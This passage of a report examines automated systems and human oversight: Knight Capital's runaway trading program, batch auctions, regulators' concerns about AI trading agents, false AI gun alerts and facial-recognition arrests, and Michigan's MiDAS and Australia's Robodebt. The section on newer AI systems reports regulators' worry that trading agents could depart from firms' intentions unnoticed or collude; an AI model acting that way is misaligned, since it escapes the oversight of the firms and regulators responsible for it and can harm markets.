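After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders in rapid succession even after a customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the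 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from elsewhere, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The firm's monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

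The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so customers' orders now activated it there as well. Removing the new code would have made sense if it had been at fault, which was a natural suspicion on its first day of use.

Knight's staff detected the trouble early and could have acted, but they kept looking for the cause while the losses grew. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Even without knowing the cause, staff could have seen that the firm was acquiring huge positions nobody had ordered. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted service to some customers, but given the team time to find the fault without losing more money. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident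 and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Limits and kill switches

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. Its market access rule requires brokers to block certain orders before they reach an exchange, including orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm met the rule, but it had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had also lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could send mistaken orders too.

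A limit applied before each trade can stop faulty orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault first. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a connected limit would have stopped the orders within about a second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped them in about 40 seconds. Choosing the limit is difficult because one low enough to catch every fault will also stop legitimate trading on a busy day. The SEC also suggested a control that compares the orders leaving a program with those entering it. At Knight, 212 orders had gone in and millions had come out, so this comparison would have exposed the fault regardless of the limit.

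A kill switch disconnects a program or a whole firm from the market, and it can be automatic or manual. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for SMARS. A manual switch is useful only if the person operating it is allowed to press it before knowing what is wrong.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. By then its parent company had merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

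### Auctions and deliberate delays

To end the race between firms, which controls inside a firm do not stop, Budish and colleagues want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders during each interval, then carry out all the matching ones at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer at £10.00. If it did not, the four other firms would have to bid against one another, pushing the price up towards £10.04. A firm that was 10 microseconds faster would gain from its speed only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds, or one ten-thousandth, of the interval.

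A tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react, so these auctions would not return trading decisions to people, but they would reduce the reward for trading even faster. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that more orders would be waiting in such a market, which should make very short crashes less likely. If thin order books cause many of the jumps, as the study by Henrichs and his co-authors suggests, this is a good reason to try batch auctions. The auctions would not have saved Knight, because a faulty program can buy unwanted shares in one auction after another.

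Exchanges have been slow to make the change. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) counted 13 American stock exchanges, all with continuous order books, and a later version, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020), reported the same for 2020. One likely reason is that exchanges sell fast data feeds and space close to their computers, which are worth more while firms compete on speed.

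Some exchanges have proposed a smaller change, a deliberate delay called a "speed bump". One version briefly delays orders that would take an existing offer but processes cancellations immediately, so a market maker can withdraw an outdated price. The drawback is that a market maker can also advertise a good price and withdraw it when somebody tries to accept. Aquilina and colleagues listed five proposals for speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, including ones from the Investors' Exchange and the London Metal Exchange, and found that regulators did not broadly agree on what to do.

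### Newer AI systems

In 2026 regulators turned their attention to AI agents that might run trading strategies with little supervision. Power Peg was a fixed set of instructions, and a test in 2005 could have revealed the fault. An agent that plans its own steps is harder to test in advance because its developers have not written those steps.

The Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for financial regulation, warned that AI agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the board proposed non-binding limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. In a survey cited in the report, 52 per cent of respondents from the financial sector already used agents, although more than half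 of those were only running pilots. The report lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as uses.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also said that investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of agents could grow rapidly. She feared that agents which respond to the same prompts in the same way "could amplify volatility in stress", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The Bank is studying such herding with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. In November its Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject and examined what might happen when many agents react to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jonathan Hall,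 a committee member, also raised the risk that trading agents might collude, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

This worry resembles the crowding model, in which programs crowd together because they are too simple to have many strategies. AI agents can draw on far more information, which ought to make them more varied, but they may still act alike if many firms build them on the same few AI models. The risk the regulators describe depends on how widely firms adopt these systems, and the Bank's research has not yet settled how alike the agents would be.

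Breeden mentioned market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Stopping all firms at once would avoid the trouble that their separate safety systems caused in May 2010.

The Financial Stability Board's proposal for human approval above a threshold would return large transactions to human review, and keep them few enough for the reviewer to examine each one. It would be less useful against many small transactions. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a reviewer who saw only unusually large trades might have seen none of them. The threshold would have to apply to the running total to catch a failure like Knight's.

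## Police action on AI alerts and face matches

Police officers increasingly act on alerts from software that searches camera images for guns or for the faces of wanted people. A person still has to decide whether to act, because the software cannot send a patrol car or make an arrest. Even so, armed officers in Maryland handcuffed four students over an alert that three officials had already cancelled, and detectives in several American states have jailed innocent people after a false face match. Months in jail cannot be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. The officials in Maryland had minutes to prevent the mistake, while the detectives had days or weeks.

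### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

In 2023 the public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, began using a system from Omnilert that searches security camera images for guns. The schools and the county police explained the procedure in a joint statement, reproduced in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*. Trained safety staff at the school system's central office review each alert and either validate it and call the police, or cancel it. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for information.

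On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. The system flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. Most of the times below come from the joint statement, and the dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues the alert |
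| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Many of the officers had their guns drawn. According to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, they ordered the students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no weapon.

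Human reviewers had cancelled the alert within two minutes, which left 17 minutes to tell everyone else. The Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports the findings of a later investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Omnilert says it notified all of them of the cancellation. But the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that a user doing this on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal said she had tried to reach the safety staff, and said she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

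Her call also started a second report, of a suspicious person with a weapon, which the cancellation did not affect. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Any of the ten police recipients could have told the responding officers that it was a false alarm. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports that the students' lawyer has asked why none did. The lawsuit alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

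The students accuse the principal of overriding the cancellation, but school officials have said she did not know about it, and a court may have to settle the dispute. In either case, the image should have become unavailable, or carried a large "cancelled" mark, as soon as the safety staff rejected it. The police dispatcher could also have called the safety office before sending anyone. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and the use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

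The schools have had thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. Omnilert defends the system's sensitivity by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That is reasonable if somebody reliable checks every alert, but it makes bypassing the check dangerous, and the principal's phone call at Kenwood bypassed it.

### How software matches a face

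Facial recognition involves the same choice between false alarms and misses. The software turns a photograph of a face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares that template with those of other photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the software reports a possible match. With a higher threshold, the software makes fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

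Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* distinguishes two ways police use these scores. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If a score exceeds the threshold, nearby officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. In a retrospective search, detectives search a database for faces similar to a picture of an unknown suspect. The software typically returns a list of candidates, with the most similar first.

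If the suspect is not in the database, everyone on the candidate list is innocent of the crime. The top candidate may still look a lot like the suspect, and a larger database is likely to contain a closer lookalike. A score of 85 per cent therefore shows only how similar the software rates the two pictures, not an 85 per cent chance that the police have found the right person.

### False alerts in a crowd

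Even a very low error rate produces false alerts when cameras scan enough people. Suppose they scan 100,000 faces and the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist, or about ten people. If 50 wanted people are in the crowd and the software finds 40 of them, 40 of the 50 alerts are correct. If only five wanted people are there and it finds four, only 4 of the 14 alerts are correct. The software is equally accurate in both crowds, but an officer should trust an alert much less in the second.

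British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got a single alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The rate of false alerts per face scanned was very low, even though every alert was false. The trial cost more than £320,000 and led to no arrests from alerts.

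Police forces usually publish false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which makes the error rate look tiny. In a 2026 trial, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong. The false alerts were 0.0009 per cent of faces but nearly 4 per cent of alerts. The second figure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody.

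### The police case in London

London's Metropolitan Police have the strongest published figures in favour of live facial recognition. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Over a quarter of these concerned violence against women and girls. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them.

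The force expanded its use of the technology in 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, resulted in 173 arrests from more than 470,000 passers-by, or about one for every 2,700. Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026) reports that 214 alerts at the Notting Hill Carnival in August contributed to 121 of the 636 arrests, about twice the previous year's 61.

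Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* objects that the police did not want to arrest most of the people their cameras flagged. But an alert can still be correct if it doesn't lead to an arrest. Watchlists include registered sex offenders whose court conditions the police want to check, and at the 2026 Carnival officers identified 86 of them and arrested seven. The campaigners also object that cameras scan millions of people whom nobody suspects, an objection that would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

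Bias is harder to judge from so few errors. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant and promised to keep it under review. The arrest figures also lack a comparison, because nobody has established how many of those 962 people would have come to police attention anyway.

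False alerts did little harm in London largely because officers checked them on the spot. They could compare the person's face with the watchlist picture and ask for identification. They already had a reason to look for the person on the list, so they only had to find out whether this was the same person. A detective with a retrospective match has to establish much more, including whether the person had anything to do with the crime.

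Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, marked three recommendations as urgent in a 2026 audit of the Metropolitan Police. All three concerned retrospective facial recognition searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The British government plans a law on police facial recognition and an independent regulator with the power to pause deployments.

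### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to defraud banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. In *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, Sottile (2026) traced how the investigation led to Angela Lipps, a grandmother living more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

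Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. It returned Lipps as a potential suspect. They shared the result with Fargo's detectives but did not seek charges in their own case. They told MPR News (2026) that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also sent in the surveillance photographs of the thief. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later admitted that they should have submitted those photographs to a state intelligence centre whose staff are trained in facial recognition. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the detective in charge compared the match with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures. This added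 little, because the software had selected her for looking like the woman on the card. Zibolski said his officers had also taken steps that did not rely on AI, but it remains unclear what other evidence connected Lipps to the thefts.

A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, where nobody interviewed her. After her transfer to Fargo, her lawyer there asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors told the detective about the new evidence on 12 December and dropped the charges on 23 December. Lipps left jail the next day, 163 days after her arrest, having lost her home and her car.

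Facial recognition did not cause all of that delay. Fargo police said they could not tell whether Lipps had stayed in Tennessee so long because of a probation violation or because she had fought extradition. Zibolski also said that the local jail had no easy way to tell his department it was holding someone on the department's warrant. But the bank records already existed when the judge signed the warrant, and the detective could have looked for them first. Lipps sued in September 2026. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, her complaint also alleges that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage does not.

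Fargo police have stopped using matches from West Fargo's system. The head of investigations will review all facial recognition identifications once a month, which may be too late to prevent a wrongful arrest. Zibolski explained in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) that a supervisor will also be able to ask for further checks before detectives take a case to prosecutors. This should be more useful than the monthly review.

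### Why a second look may not help

People are bad at comparing strangers' faces, even with plenty of time. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. Practice alone therefore appears not to improve accuracy, though suitable selection and training can.

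Knowing the software's answer makes the comparison harder still. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a decision that the pair was or was not a match. Their ratings moved towards that decision, whether they believed it came from a computer or a human. They were still as good at telling matching pairs from different ones, so they had not stopped looking at the faces. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore not be enough, and it would be safer to hide the earlier decision from them. However, the volunteers were not detectives working on a case, and detectives can also look for evidence unrelated to faces.

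In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a car park and then discovered that it was stolen. Face-matching software rated Jalil Richardson an 85 per cent match for the seller. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. The only other investigative step that police identified was showing a photo line-up to the buyer and his brother. Richardson spent 86 days in custody, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

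The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is suing over another arrest in the area, explained why such a line-up proves little. The software finds an innocent person who resembles the criminal, and police then fill the line-up with pictures of people who resemble that person rather than the criminal. A witness who picks the face closest to the one they remember may well pick the software's candidate, so their choice does not independently confirm the match.

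A correct face match can still lead to a wrongful arrest. In another Jacksonville case, an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl received sexual messages with photographs of a man. Facial recognition correctly identified the man in the photographs, a supermarket assistant manager, and deputies arrested him. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) found that somebody else had taken his pictures from the internet and sent them. Even a perfect facial recognition system would have made no difference, because the police needed to find out who had sent the messages.

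### How often police skip corroboration

The best evidence on police practice comes from a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025, which Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* summarizes. The reporters identified 75 American police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

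In about two-thirds of the departments with usable records, officers made arrests without corroborating the face match, though the share of arrests made this way may be different. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", according to a passage of the article posted on Slashdot.

The number of known wrongful arrests is small but growing. By January 2025, the Post had counted at least eight in the United States. The ACLU had counted 14 by April 2026 and 15 by June, and in September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research and advocacy group, put the figure at 16 or more. Some of the increase comes from older cases that were discovered later. Kimberlee Williams, the 14th person on the ACLU's list, went to jail in 2021.

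These figures are probably too low, because many defendants never learn that software suggested their name. *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (The Washington Post, 2024) is based on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police had used the technology. Nobody knows how many facial recognition searches American police make or how many of the resulting arrests are sound, so nobody can calculate a reliable error rate.

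### Rules on corroboration and human review

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, although he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. Osorio must still prove his case. The police department's policy already treated matches only as leads, so the threat of personal liability may do more than another policy to make detectives check them.

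The Eurasia Review article proposes setting the software's suggestion aside and asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the crime. On the published evidence, the cases against Lipps and Richardson would both have failed this test.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, including systems that identify people remotely by their faces, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

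If each reviewer wrongly accepted one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in 25. But the same resemblance may deceive both reviewers, and the second may defer to the first, which is why the word "separately" matters. Even two careful reviewers can confirm only that the faces match, so they could not have cleared the man in Jacksonville whose photographs somebody else had used. Article 26 of the Act addresses that weakness for retrospective searches by forbidding police from basing a decision that harms a person legally on the match alone.

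The two-person rule does not apply to police, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a member state could exempt its police. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

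## Fraud findings issued without an official

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud, set their penalties and start collecting the money. MiDAS resolved 40,195 fraud cases without an official deciding any of them. When staff later reviewed these findings, they reversed 85 per cent. The agency was usually looking into benefits it had paid long before, so it sometimes had more than a year to check a case, compared with the days or weeks detectives had to check a false face match.

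### How MiDAS inferred an intention to deceive

A claimant commits fraud by deliberately giving false information or hiding something to get benefits. Someone who misreads a form may have to repay money but has not committed fraud. MiDAS had no means of telling the two apart, according to a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. It followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied:

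1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages their employers reported, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, due back within 10 days online or 14 days by post.
3. If no answer came, it recorded intentional fraud. Some answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
4. It sent notices of the finding and a bill, which the claimant had 30 days to appeal.
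5. If the claimant did not appeal or pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

Not answering a questionnaire is poor evidence of fraud, because the person may never have seen it. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so it sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using, and in other cases it failed to send one, as the U.S. District Court noted in another ruling.

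Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. An examiner opened a fraud case in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account. She did not answer, and more than a year later MiDAS issued a finding that she had committed fraud. It billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and not read its letters because she was no longer claiming benefits, but an official could have called her at any time during that year.

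A prompt reply did not always stop the agency from collecting. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) records that the agency eventually read the information he had sent, concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and returned the money.

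### How many findings were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from an early, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that staff had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those. Gilman, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, applies the rate to the accusations as a whole.

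The final review covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results separately for cases with and without an investigator:

| Who handled the case | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

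Investigators were wrong less often than the computer alone, but the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases, so the difference does not measure how much they helped. They were still wrong in more than two out of five cases, partly because staff used the same logic trees as MiDAS.

About halfway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the agency published its reasons for the reversals so far in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 15 per cent of the reversals, staff had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, on looking at the file again, staff found relevant information that had arrived after the original decision.

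Most of the others, 72 per cent of all the reversals, came from averaging. Employers reported one wage total for each quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over the weeks. A person who worked for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the next seven would appear to have worked all 13 weeks. According to Khadija Cole's notice, she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and been overpaid $362 in each. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

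A reversal does not prove that the claimant did nothing wrong. The agency reversed averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. Some of the claimants in those cases may have worked while claiming, but the agency had no adequate evidence that they had.

### Why Michigan removed the examiner

CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had proposed that MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review, rather than make them automatically. However, the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation, but not to accept one. This would have encouraged automation bias, since accepting was less work.

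CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. It suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to innocent explanations, such as a mistake, and in return describing the accusation clearly on the form. The agency replaced its questionnaire but left out the clearer wording, and the new form had no warning that failing to reply would result in a fraud finding.

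The motives were largely financial. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, connects the project with the state's budget crisis. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that the state spent about $44 million on it and that the number of people suspected of fraud soon rose fivefold. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

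Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* treats the case as an example of a government enriching itself by taking people's property unlawfully. The fund's growth does not show that officials built MiDAS for that purpose, because a system that caught more real fraud would also bring in more penalties. But the extra income gave the agency little reason to question the fivefold rise.

The agency had early warnings. In April 2014 an administrative judge threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker, Robert Kester, and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS, according to Government Technology. Kester had correctly reported that he had quit his job. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge by April 2015. The agency had saved its examiners' time partly by leaving judges to find the mistakes after claimants had been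 billed.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he recommended against the fraud rules but that his advice "went unheeded". The 2021 judgment in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* does not make clear which director he told. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director from April 2014, said she knew of no real problems with MiDAS. She had its automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that it was finding fraud too often. When a federal official warned her the next month that an automated system could not make fraud findings, she still replied that her staff had found no rule against it. The Department of Labor formally concluded in November that the practice had broken federal regulations.

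### The agency's defence and the court cases

The agency said that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received too much money but had not intended fraud. If so, they owed the overpayment but no penalty. In Cahoo's case, the penalty made up 80 per cent of the bill.

Claimants also had to keep their addresses up to date, and some did not. But the post office returned several letters the agency had sent to one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, while the agency was taking her tax refunds and wages. Another claimant, Michelle Davison, gave the agency a new address by telephone, but it never resent the questionnaire.

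FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG argued that examiners had handled at least four of the five cases before the federal court, and called automatic decisions a "myth". The court replied that the same rules required the same result whether an employee or the computer applied them. It also noted that in Mendyk's case the computer had moved the files from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

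Julia Dale, the agency's director in 2024, said the litigation had exposed the limitations of an old computer system. A replacement was due in 2025, but *Unemployment agency balances legal duty with support for claimants* (Palmer, 2025) gave the launch date as summer 2026. New software would not have prevented the false findings if the agency had given it the same logic trees.

The argument that people could appeal had more success in June 2023, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The court found that the agency had sent notices to all four remaining plaintiffs and given them several chances to appeal before it took any money. It held that no earlier case had clearly forbidden the questionnaires and notices in these circumstances, but did not decide whether they were constitutional.

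Other claimants won more. A separate federal settlement required the agency to suspend collection and review its findings. In a statement on the agreement, the agency said it had already made many of the reforms. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes their property. The ruling allowed Bauserman's lawsuit to continue, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement. About 3,000 people shared it, receiving less than $7,000 each on average. Michigan has also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified.

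Michigan has since started using AI in its food-aid programme as well. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Daily Press, 2026) reports that the state's tool for reading cases, which is meant to reduce errors, runs on Google's Vertex AI, and compares the project with MiDAS. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what officials must check before they act on the tool's output.

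### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with an average of the total income in their tax records, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains. This calculation works only if people earn about the same all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that students and people without standard full-time jobs often have uneven incomes.

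Suppose, with simplified benefit rules, that an unemployed person receives $500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Mia works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income for the next 13 fortnights and receives $500 in each. She owes nothing. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights:

*assumed income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight*

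*assumed benefit = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100 a fortnight*

*alleged debt = 13 × ($500 − $100) = $5,200.*

An official who asked when Mia had worked would have found the error immediately. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for details, but this took time. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the missing evidence themselves, for payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. If they did not supply better figures, the department could use the average. It therefore treated missing payslips much as Michigan treated an unanswered questionnaire, although it was claiming debts rather than alleging fraud.

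Robodebt was meant to save public money. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Robodebt Royal Commission's summary of its 2023 report. The report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), criticises how far public servants went to please ministers who wanted savings. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did". Investigating each case would have reduced the savings, because it would have taken staff time and shown that some people owed nothing.

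Lawyers and officials had seen the problem before the scheme began. In January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services repeatedly told its sister department that the law would need changing. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that said the law might need changing. But according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use income averaging. The commission found the proposal misleading.

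Later objections did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual cases. The department could lose each case without changing its method for everyone else. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, notes that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averages.

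By then the scheme had raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it had wrongly recovered over $750 million from 381,000 people and that the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and recommended a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it.

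### The right to a human decision

European law already had a rule against decisions of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a fraud penalty clearly would.

The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The third exception matters most for benefits, because a government that wants to automate welfare decisions can also propose a law that permits this.

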